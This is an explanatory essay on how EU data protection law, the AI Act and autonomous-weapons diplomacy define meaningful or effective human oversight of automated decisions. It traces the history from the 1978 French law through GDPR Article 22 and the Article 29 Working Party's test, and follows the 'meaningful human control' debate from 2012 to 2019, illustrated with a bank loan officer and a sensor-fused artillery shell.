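# Meaningful human control in EU data protection and autonomous weapons debates, and its use for AI oversight rules

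## What the three legal phrases ask of a human

Laws on automated decisions often require a human to take part. A bank, for example, may have a model score loan applications and a loan officer confirm each result. A rejected applicant can then reasonably ask whether the officer did anything beyond signing off on the refusal. Three legal phrases bear on that question. European data protection law uses the idea of "meaningful" human intervention. Campaigners and many diplomats want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can "effectively" oversee the systems it classes as high-risk.

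The bank bought the model from a software company. The model takes in an applicant's income and payment history and returns a score and a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan. The loan officer sees both on her screen and clicks to confirm, and the bank sends its letter.

To be more than a formality, the reviewer needs real power to reject a recommendation. She loses most of that power if confirming takes one click but disagreeing takes a written justification and a manager's signature. She needs to see the application itself, because a score alone gives her no basis for disagreeing. She also needs time to read it, and enough knowledge of lending and of the model to notice when a score looks wrong. Her position in the bank matters too, because she will be held responsible if she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, but she can blame the model if she confirms a bad recommendation.

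The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same points in general form. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) borrows four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a means to intervene. The operator must have enough information to evaluate the system's decisions and enough agency to override them. She must also have "fitting intentions", which roughly means that she is trying to get fair decisions and not just to clear the queue. These conditions are necessary, but an officer could still decide badly when all four are met.

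### The phrases side by side

| Phrase | Whom it protects | Who bears the duty | Binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" human intervention (data protection) | The person whom the decision concerns | The controller, meaning the organisation responsible for the data processing (here the bank) | The rule on automated decisions is binding; the word "meaningful" comes from guidance |
| "Meaningful human control" (weapons) | Civilians above all | States, and the commanders who use the weapons | No |
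| "Effectively overseen" (AI Act) | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system puts at risk | The provider, who develops and markets the system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally | Yes, but for credit scoring it applies only from 2 December 2027 |

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the EU's main privacy law. As adopted, its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. The article mentions "human intervention", though people often quote the GDPR as saying "meaningful human intervention". The GDPR uses "meaningful" elsewhere, to describe the information a controller must give people about the logic of an automated decision.

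The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human involvement" comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body on data protection. The Working Party wrote that oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the person overseeing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Regulators rely heavily on this test. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats it and adds that the human's part must have a certain "relevance and capacity". But guidance only interprets the law, and a court can read Article 22 of the GDPR differently. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since put "meaningful human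 involvement" into the statute, in an Article 22A that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

"Meaningful human control", the weapons phrase, has the weakest legal footing of the three because no treaty contains it. It is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for what an autonomous weapon system does. Once someone has activated such a system, it identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, says the choice of target is based on sensor processing and not on human input. States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews, in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), reported that in November 2026 they gave themselves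 two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will bind anyone. Their drafts instead use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds states whatever weapon they use, but it has no specific rule about the human's role.

The question of whom such a rule would protect is also less settled than it looks in the table. The joint statement is mostly about civilians. Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous systems that directly target human beings, which would presumably protect soldiers too. *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* (Kowalczewska, 2024) compares the weapons debate with the AI Act and finds that the military discussion of who bears the duty puts more weight on the user, particularly commanders, than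 on the company that built the system.

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, here the software company, and the deployer, here the bank. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of July 2026) requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, which is mainly the provider's responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank's model is almost certainly high-risk, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* guide gives credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as an example. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the start date is December 2027, and a system already on the market by then comes under the Act only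 if its design changes significantly afterwards. So a bank that keeps its old model might not owe this duty for some time.

The two EU laws treat the loan officer's involvement differently. Under the GDPR, her real involvement takes the decision out of Article 22, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. The bank therefore has a reason to claim that her involvement is real, and the Working Party's test exists largely to check that claim. The AI Act gives the bank no such exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within the high-risk list, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

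A narrow exemption covers systems that do only procedural or preparatory work, and the human's role can help to show how little such a system does. The exemption does not cover profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. That definition fairly describes a credit score. The guidelines are still a draft, but on this reading the bank has to provide a capable overseer whether or not it calls the decision human.

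### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human oversight by the human's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, reaches a result and acts on it. A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. A human out of the loop takes no part while the system runs.

The loan officer is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the model issued decisions itself while she watched a dashboard and could pause it, and out of the loop if the bank removed her supervision entirely. With a weapon, an operator who approves each strike is in the loop, and a supervisor who can call off an attack is on the loop. Humans are out of the loop when nobody supervises the system after activation.

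Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 uses these terms, and they need care because they describe only the human's position. An officer who confirms every score without reading it is in the loop just as much as a colleague who studies each file, but the law can still treat the first officer as absent. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no actual influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated.

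The Working Party also gave two loan examples. In one, a human decides whether to grant a loan based on an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human. An officer who confirms scores could fit either example depending on how she works, and a diagram of the bank's process would not show which one applies.

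### Intervening, overseeing and controlling

Three activities hide behind the general idea of human involvement, and the bank has different people doing them.

Intervening means changing one decision. The loan officer intervenes when she reads a file, finds that the model marked the applicant down for a missed payment that was the bank's mistake, and grants the loan anyway.

Overseeing a system means watching it run across many decisions, with the ability to stop it. For example, the head of lending might notice that refusals in one district have doubled since the last software update, and suspend the model. The officer could hardly have noticed this, because she sees one file at a time and each refusal might look defensible by itself. However, the head of lending will never see the letter about the missed payment.

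Controlling a system through its design means deciding in advance what it can do. The software company chooses which data the model uses. The bank sets the score below which the model recommends refusal, and could send some applications to a person without a score. These choices shape every later decision, including what the officer sees and can change, but the people who make them have to guess which cases will come up.

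Official usage is looser than this. The Working Party used "oversight of the decision" for what is called "intervention" here, and the EDPS defines human oversight broadly enough to include both monitoring a system's operations and stepping in. The difference still has practical consequences. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that similar conditions make human involvement meaningful in solely and partly automated systems, but that a solely automated system needs human intervention only case by case, as a safeguard. If the bank's model decides alone, and the law permits that, a person has to review the files of applicants who ask for it. If the bank wants to say that its decisions are not solely automated, the officer has to take a meaningful part in every decision.

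Article 14 of the AI Act covers all three activities, since overseers must be able to override a particular output and to monitor and stop the system, and the provider must design for this. The weapons debate is the most concerned with design, because once someone has activated a weapon that picks its own targets, there may be no individual decision left for a human to intervene in. Any control people have then depends on how they built the weapon and on when and where they chose to use it.

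### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when there is evidence against that output. The AI Act is one of the few laws to name this bias. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces.

The words "too much" matter in that definition. If the loan officer confirms a sound recommendation after reading a file that supports it, she has relied on the model and done nothing wrong. She shows automation bias if she reads the letter about the missed payment and still confirms the refusal because she assumes there must be a good reason for the low score. Her record shows a confirmation in both cases. The share of recommendations a reviewer accepts is therefore poor evidence of automation bias on its own, since a high share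 could mean that she defers to the model or that the model is good.

According to the EDPS, a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, even if a person signs off at the end. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to arrange its oversight accordingly. The EDPS says its paper does not interpret the law, so this is advice about practice.

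### Counting and working

Suppose the bank's model gets 5 of every 100 applications wrong. One loan officer overrides exactly those five, while her colleague overrides five that the model got right. Both have the authority to change decisions, read the whole file, and change the outcome in 5% of cases. On the Working Party's criteria, it is hard to see why only one of them would count as meaningfully involved. Yet the first officer leaves the bank with no errors and the second with ten. A third officer who read every file and confirmed all 100 recommendations would leave five errors, fewer than the second, but would look much more like a rubber stamp.

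The second officer may lack the competence that the Working Party requires. But to establish that, someone would have to measure competence by results, and the guidelines set no error rate for doing so. Results are also hard to measure, because a bank finds out whether its borrowers repay but rarely whether the applicants it refused would have.

The EDPS would probably exclude the second officer, because it defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Under those definitions the two words mean nearly the same thing, and both depend on what happens to the applicants. The Working Party's version depends on the reviewer's powers, her competence, the data she considers and her influence on the result. A regulator can check much of that by reading the bank's procedures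 and talking to its staff, without knowing whether any loan decision was right.

Lawyers and diplomats developed the word "meaningful" mostly to settle when a human's involvement counts. The AI Act requires effective oversight, which seems to mean that the involvement must work. It is unclear whether a standard made for the first purpose can also serve the second.

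## 1978 to 2018: from a ban on machine-only decisions to meaningful intervention

The European rule on automated decisions began in France. Under the French data protection act of 6 January 1978, a court could not base a judgment about someone's conduct, even in part, on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private bodies could take a profile into account, but they could not make it the only basis ("seul fondement" in the Sénat's text of the bill) for a decision.

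A French judge therefore could not use a profile in a judgment, even after also reading the file. A French bank could use one as long as it also based its decision on something else. The EU later copied only the looser limit, and lawyers have argued ever since about what else a decision must be based on.

Under Article 1, which gave the act's reasons, computing had to serve every citizen and could not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 3, which Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000) quotes in translation, let people find out and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them. The act came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the first report of CNIL, the authority that the act set up (*1er rapport annuel 1978-1980*, 1980).

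### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Few countries copied the French rule. Bygrave lists only Portugal and Spain before the EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC, its main data protection law from 1995 until the GDPR replaced it. Article 15 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" such as creditworthiness, if those decisions had legal effects on the person or significantly affected them.

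Bygrave quotes two explanations that the European Commission gave for the rule while drafting the Directive. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and would lose that chance if powerful institutions decided solely on the basis of their "data shadow", the image of them in the institutions' records. In 1992 it worried that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, which has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and abdicate their responsibility. Bygrave sees a concern for human dignity behind both explanations, and thinks that being judged by a machine could be an insult in itself, at least in some circumstances.

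A loan officer would have to do different things to satisfy each of these reasons. If the concern is dignity, someone at the bank should consider the applicant as a person, even if the answer stays the same. If it is participation, the officer has to hear from the applicant, and being careful is not enough. The 1992 concern is harder to address because it is about the human decision-maker. An officer who trusts the score too much is what the Commission feared, yet her bank could cite her involvement as proof that it had not decided solely by machine.

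In 1992 the Commission wrote that a bank could grant loans on the score alone, but that after a bad score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. On this model, a person studies the case before the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant doesn't have to ask. The Commission also wrote that the rule prohibited the "strict application" of a system's results, and that "human judgement must have its place".

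Bygrave used that passage to interpret the word "solely". On a very strict reading, Article 15 would cover nothing, because people write the programs and so no decision is solely automated. He proposed that the word covers any decision-making process in which nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if the organisation formally ascribes the decision to a member of staff. His proposal contains most of the test that regulators adopted in 2017.

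### Why Article 15 was little used

FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. Drawing on earlier work by Mendoza and Bygrave, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) call Article 15 "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented" in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*.

Bygrave anticipated the problem, comparing the right to a house of cards because it depended on four conditions and collapsed if any of them failed. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal or significant effects, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and the processing had to evaluate personal aspects of someone. A bank machine that refuses cash because the account is empty fails the last condition, since it doesn't evaluate the customer's character. An automated refusal based on the customer's payment history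 meets it. But if a bank employee then looks over each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the right doesn't apply.

A successful objection did not achieve much either. On Bygrave's reading, a bank that received a valid objection had to critically review the criteria behind the decision but didn't have to change them. Article 15 also had exceptions. A bank could automate a decision about a contract if it granted the applicant's request or took suitable measures to protect the applicant's interests. The Directive's only example of such a measure was an arrangement for applicants to give their point of view.

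Countries that implemented the Directive also disagreed about what kind of rule this was. Belgium wrote a prohibition into its law, while Norway gave people a right that applied only if they invoked it. An applicant in Norway who didn't know that a computer had scored him was unlikely to do so.

The rule may have been neglected partly because there was little to sue about. In 2000 Bygrave thought that fully automated decisions of this kind were still "far from widespread". Without any case law, it is hard to say how much of the neglect came from the drafting.

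### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 took over from Article 15.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. It mentions profiling but does not require it, so Bygrave's fourth condition no longer applies. For example, the Article 29 Working Party treats speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence as automated decisions even if nobody has profiled the driver. The word "similarly" is also new, and the Working Party takes it to mean that only serious effects count. Recital 71, which explains Article 22 in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical example of such an effect.

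Under paragraph 2, an organisation may still decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The consent exception was not in Article 15. The Working Party interprets "necessary" narrowly, so an automated decision does not qualify if another effective and less intrusive method exists. It would accept automated sifting by an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A bank that already employs loan officers would probably find necessity harder to show.

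Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Of these safeguards, the Directive had mentioned only the chance to express a point of view. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list them.

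Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in decisions made under the exceptions. The organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Recital 71 goes further than Article 22 by adding a right to an explanation of the decision and stating that such decisions should not concern children. A recital guides interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself. The Working Party declined to treat the line about children as an absolute ban because Article 22 doesn't repeat it. Under the recital, organisations should also correct inaccuracies and reduce the risk of errors, so by 2016 the reasons for the rule included accuracy as well as dignity and participation.

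In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) argue that Article 22 on its face protects people better than Article 15, though they have doubts about how much better. Lazcoz and de Hert report that others have compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because its exceptions are so broad.

### A prohibition or a right to object?

Paragraph 1 can be read as letting a bank automate its loan decisions until an applicant objects, or as prohibiting automated decisions unless one of the exceptions applies. The Working Party chose the prohibition in its draft guidelines, adopted on 3 October 2017. It took comments on the draft until 28 November, according to *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017), one of the responses.

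The guidelines alarmed some respondents. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published during the consultation by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, complained that a simple "right to opt out" had become a "full blown prohibition". It argued that the Working Party had gone well beyond the GDPR and could harm organisations that use automated decisions at scale. The GDPR's wording gave the complaint some support, because Article 22 is worded as a right and sits in the chapter on rights.

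Privacy International's *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017) welcomed the prohibition. The campaign group argued that organisations often profile people without their knowledge, so those people can't object. National versions of Article 15 that depended on the person acting first had the same weakness.

The Working Party kept its reading in the final version of February 2018 and gave its reasons in an annex. The chapter on rights also contains duties that organisations must meet without being asked, such as telling people how their data is used. Recital 71 lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that others are not. The Working Party also argued that a person cannot both consent and object to the same processing, so a right to object would make the consent exception meaningless. That argument is weaker than it looks, because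 consent could be read as waiving that right in advance.

Its argument about human intervention is better. If Article 22 were a right to object, an applicant could get human intervention by objecting. But under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can also get it by asking for it under paragraph 3. The exceptions would hardly change anything, so it would be strange to include them.

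Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal scholars have agreed with the Working Party, but note that Tosoni (2021) defends the right to object. The European Commission has since proposed rewriting the article.

### Two roles for the human

The loan officer can appear at two different points in Article 22, and her presence has a different legal effect at each.

Article 22 does not apply if she takes a real part before the bank decides. If the model decides alone under one of the exceptions, the article still applies, and her review on request is one of the safeguards that make the decision lawful. Lazcoz and de Hert call her a human in the loop in the first case and a human out of the loop in the second, where she acts only after the system has decided.

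The Working Party asks for similar qualities in both roles. A reviewer brought in on request needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides. The new material matters in practice because an officer who takes part before the decision usually has only what the bank collected, while someone reviewing a refusal has the applicant's complaint, perhaps with a letter showing that the missed payment was the bank's mistake.

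If the officer takes a real part in every decision, Article 22 doesn't require the bank to justify automation with a contract, a law or explicit consent, to review refusals on request, or to let applicants contest them. The GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of an automated decision doesn't apply either, although the Working Party considers it good practice to do so. The rest of the GDPR, including its rules on fairness and accuracy, still applies to the score.

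This is a sensible trade if the officer judges the application herself, because getting human judgement before a refusal is better than having to ask for it later. If the officer only clicks to confirm, the applicant gets no real judgement before the refusal and has lost the right to demand it afterwards.

### Why a bank might add a nominal reviewer

Some invented figures show what the bank stands to gain. Suppose it receives 1,000 loan applications a month and refuses 400 of them.

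- If an officer reads every file for 15 minutes, the bank needs 250 hours of her time.
- If the model decides alone and one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review, then 20 reviews of 15 minutes take 5 hours.
- If an officer spends 10 seconds confirming each result, she needs a little under 3 hours.

A nominal reviewer is far cheaper than a real one, but she saves hardly any time compared with review on request. She mainly helps the bank avoid the conditions of Article 22. The bank can claim that it doesn't need an exception and that refused applicants have no right to a second review. Reading Article 22 as a prohibition probably strengthens this incentive, because the bank then has more to avoid.

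Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about the human in the loop. A refused applicant can't tell whether an officer read his file for 15 minutes or clicked past it in 10 seconds, so he doesn't know whether he still has his rights under Article 22.

Adding a person who really decides is a good thing, so regulators couldn't solve this by forbidding banks to add people. The Working Party accepts that an organisation without a usable exception may go ahead "by significantly increasing the level of human intervention". But this isn't always possible, because under the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, as summarised by the AEPD, a score from an outside agency can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively.

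### The Working Party's test and three versions of the job

On 6 February 2018, the Working Party adopted the final version of its guidelines, known as WP251, which include a five-part test for distinguishing real human involvement from nominal involvement. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party that year, endorsed the guidelines. Under the test, an organisation must not fabricate human involvement, and oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of the processing.

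How much the whole test demands depends on the details of the officer's job. Here are three ways the bank could arrange it:

- **She confirms.** She sees the score and the recommendation, and handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day. The bank's rules let her reject any recommendation.
- **She refers.** She reads each file in full. If she disagrees with the model, she sends a short note to her manager, who sees the note and the score and decides.
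- **She decides.** She reads each file in full, can phone the applicant, knows the model's weak spots, and grants or refuses the loan herself.

| Criterion | She confirms | She refers | She decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fabricated involvement | Fails if she routinely applies the model's results | Passes if her notes sometimes change the result | Passes |
| More than a token gesture | Fails | Passes for her, doubtful for her manager | Passes |
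| Authority to change the decision | Has it on paper | Only her manager has it | Has it |
| Competence to change the decision | May have it, but has little to apply it to | Has it, if the bank trained her | Has it |
| All relevant data considered | Fails | She considers it, her manager doesn't | Passes |
| Involvement recorded | The bank should record that she sees only the score | The bank should record who can change the result | The bank should record that she decides before the letter goes out |

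The confirming officer has 96 seconds per application. The AEPD, which turned the Working Party's criteria into a checklist, gives a more extreme example. Someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, has to read 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD says would not generally be feasible. But even with an hour per application, the confirming officer would fail, because her screen shows only the score and the recommendation.

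The officer who refers the case to her manager is harder to classify. Between them they meet every criterion, but the Working Party describes a single person who considers the data and has the authority to change the decision. In this bank, only the manager can change the result, and he or she hasn't read the file. The AEPD gives a similar example of a prison officer who handles a report with an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. However well he knows the prisoner, he lacks what the AEPD calls competence because he can't alter the prediction or the judge's decision.

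The bank could make the manager read every file that the officer refers to him. That would fix the cases in which she disagrees with the model. But when she agrees, the manager never sees the file, and the only person who reviewed it could do no more than refer it to someone else. The guidelines do not make clear whether the power to refer a case is enough authority. A bank could reasonably argue that it is, if managers usually follow the officer's notes.

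The officer who decides passes easily, but she could lose her authority without any change to her job description. The AEPD asks whether the organisation puts pressure on reviewers, for instance by limiting how many automated decisions they may dispute. If the bank allows her ten overrides a month, then after the tenth she is in the same position as the officer who confirms until the month ends.

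In its draft, the Article 29 Working Party wanted the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data". Privacy International objected that this isn't always feasible with machine learning and doesn't prove meaningful involvement. The final version says "all the relevant data", which suits the loan officer better. She would learn little from reading the hundreds of variables a credit model might use, and the letter about the bank's mistake may not be among them. But someone has to decide what is relevant. The AEPD would include data that the system ignored but the reviewer considers necessary for the case, so she would make at least part of that decision.

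The draft's passage on the test had no line about recording human involvement. The final version added one after Privacy International called the impact assessment a natural place to assess whether a decision is solely automated, though other respondents may have asked for it too. A regulator can compare the written record with what the loan officer actually does. The bank also can't avoid the assessment by adding a nominal reviewer. The GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive profiling on which serious decisions are "based". It omits the word "solely" here, and the Working Party takes this to include decisions in which humans take part. But the bank writes the assessment itself, and "a loan officer reviews every application" could describe all three versions of the job.

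### Conditions without a measure

The Working Party's guidelines set no numerical threshold for any of their criteria and no procedure for checking them. They don't specify, for example, how long a reviewer should spend on a file. A regulator would easily conclude that the officer who confirms 300 scores a day isn't providing meaningful oversight, but would find it harder to judge an officer who gets six minutes per file and sees most of the data.

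Privacy International raised this during the consultation and asked for a fuller explanation of what qualifies as human intervention. It proposed that the reviewer should be able to determine whether a profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination. She would need enough technical understanding to do this, and the system would have to be sufficiently interpretable and auditable. This is closer to a testable standard, though it still sets no numerical threshold. A bank could, for example, give its officers some files with known errors and count how many they catch.

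The proposal could also be very demanding. Privacy International asked whether decisions produced by a model that nobody can interpret always fall under Article 22, since no human could be meaningfully involved. If so, an opaque model's decisions might fall under the article even when the officer reads every file and decides for herself. The Working Party neither adopted the proposal nor answered the question in its final passage on human involvement.

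Leaving the numbers out has some merit. The guidelines cover job applications and welfare benefits as well as loans, and a sensible reading time for one would be unreasonable for another. A fixed figure would also be easy to game, since a bank could give its staff a quota of overrides regardless of which decisions they overrode.

Lazcoz and de Hert accept the Working Party's standard but think much work remains on what "meaningful" requires. They would make human intervention part of the organisation's accountability, rather than mainly an individual right. The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so Lazcoz and de Hert think the bank should use its impact assessment to evaluate the officer's role continuously, and should have evidence that her involvement is meaningful. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, which has the data. It also lets the bank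 choose how to measure meaningful involvement, at least until a regulator or a court objects, and the bank has an incentive to choose a lenient measure.

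## 2012 to 2019: meaningful human control enters the weapons debate

The debate on autonomous weapons began much later than the debate on automated decisions. Two documents from November 2012 shaped it. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. On 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which lets the US military develop and use such weapons under certain conditions.

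In its announcement of the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) objected that these weapons would lack the human qualities that can keep soldiers from killing civilians. It also warned that the law would be a weaker deterrent if nobody could be held accountable for the harm the weapons caused.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Much as the campaigners do, the directive defines these weapons as ones that, once activated, operate without "further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by FAS, a US science policy organisation). States have never agreed on a common definition, and Tan (2026) still complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on one.

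The main rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as the directive is called, is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It does say which weapons need special permission, and this depends on how much the weapon does by itself:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected, go through the normal approval process. If one of them sits on an unmanned platform that loses contact with its operator, it must not pick new targets.
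- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may select targets under the normal process only to defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons without a supervisor may use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These categories roughly match a human in, on and out of the loop. Any other use needs the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. The officials have to confirm, among other things, that trained operators can understand the weapon's interface and deactivate the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

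The directive therefore does not prohibit a weapon that finds and attacks people without supervision. Three officials would have to approve it twice and decide what level of human judgement is appropriate.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text but kept the sentence on human judgement and the two rounds of senior approval. Under the new version, weapons should stay within the geographic area and timeframe the commander intended. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI and sets up a working group on autonomous weapons. A widened exemption now lets supervised systems defend unmanned vehicles and vessels without senior review. The department's news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stated that the directive's core had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the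 revision was not radical, and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could limit the human judgement of commanders and operators. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had endorsed a draft bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

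### Article 36 and the operator at the button

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in a criticism of the British government.

Shortly before Article 36 published *Killer Robots* (2013), a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the aircraft's control system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law (IHL). *Killer Robots* pointed out that the minister's promise couldn't settle the matter, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. A government could therefore let a weapon do everything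 else and still claim that a human controlled it.

Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three requirements. The operator and the people planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, and the likely effects of the attack. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

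Article 36 developed the point in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats. It argued that having a person in or on the loop does not ensure meaningful control, and gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This operator approves every strike and could stop any of them by not pressing the button, but has no basis for choosing which to stop. The loan officer who confirms a score without seeing the file is in the same position, and the Article 29 Working Party reached much the same conclusion about such reviewers four years later.

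Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, reduced the demand for meaningful human control to two premises (Article 36, 2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Anyone who accepts both premises must accept that substantial human control is necessary, but the premises don't determine how substantial it must be.

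Moyes did not insist on the word "meaningful", because he thought "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states worked out what control consists of. He still preferred "meaningful", partly because "appropriate" depends on context, while "effective" and "sufficient" depend on outcomes. The EU later chose "effectively" for the AI Act, although Article 36 had considered and rejected "effective" partly because it depends on outcomes.

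Diplomats quickly began using the phrase. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 parties to the UN's weapons convention, the CCW, agreed in November 2013 to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Representatives of 87 nations attended the meeting in Geneva the following May (Human Rights Watch, 2014). The group Article 36 asked there for a treaty with a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control (*Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, 2014). This obligation would also prohibit any weapon that operates without the necessary control, so states would not have to describe in advance weapons that did not yet exist.

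### The four elements, applied to a shell

The 2016 paper lists four elements of control. They are easier to follow with a real weapon, like the sensor-fused artillery shell that Article 36 described in 2013. The shell flies to an area that a commander has chosen. Its sensors then search for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match without a human approving the final target.

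The first element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The commander has to be able to predict how the shell will respond and understand roughly how it works. If it fails, it should fail without causing the kind of harm she wants to avoid.

The next element is accurate information about the aim of the attack, the technology and the context. For example, Article 36 noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could have a heat signature that fits the weapon's target pattern. A commander can't judge the risk of firing without knowing both this and whether any such vehicles are in the area.

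The commander must also apply her judgement in time, because information about an area goes out of date. A shell searches only briefly, so her decision to fire may be enough. If a system operates for longer, someone may need to be able to stop it.

The last element is a framework of accountability covering both the commander and the wider organisation that produced the weapon and the information she relied on.

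Article 36 argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control. In an invented example, suppose that one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre of a district without the commander knowing. If a shell searches one square kilometre for two minutes, it has about a 1 in 30 chance of encountering one. If a drone searches 25 square kilometres for six hours, the commander should expect 150 of them. Her decision to attack may have been equally careful in both cases, but for the drone it relied on information that soon became outdated.

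Moyes acknowledged that the elements have no thresholds. He wrote that each involves a test of sufficiency, but he did not say how much information about an area is sufficient. The Working Party's criteria for human reviewers also lack thresholds.

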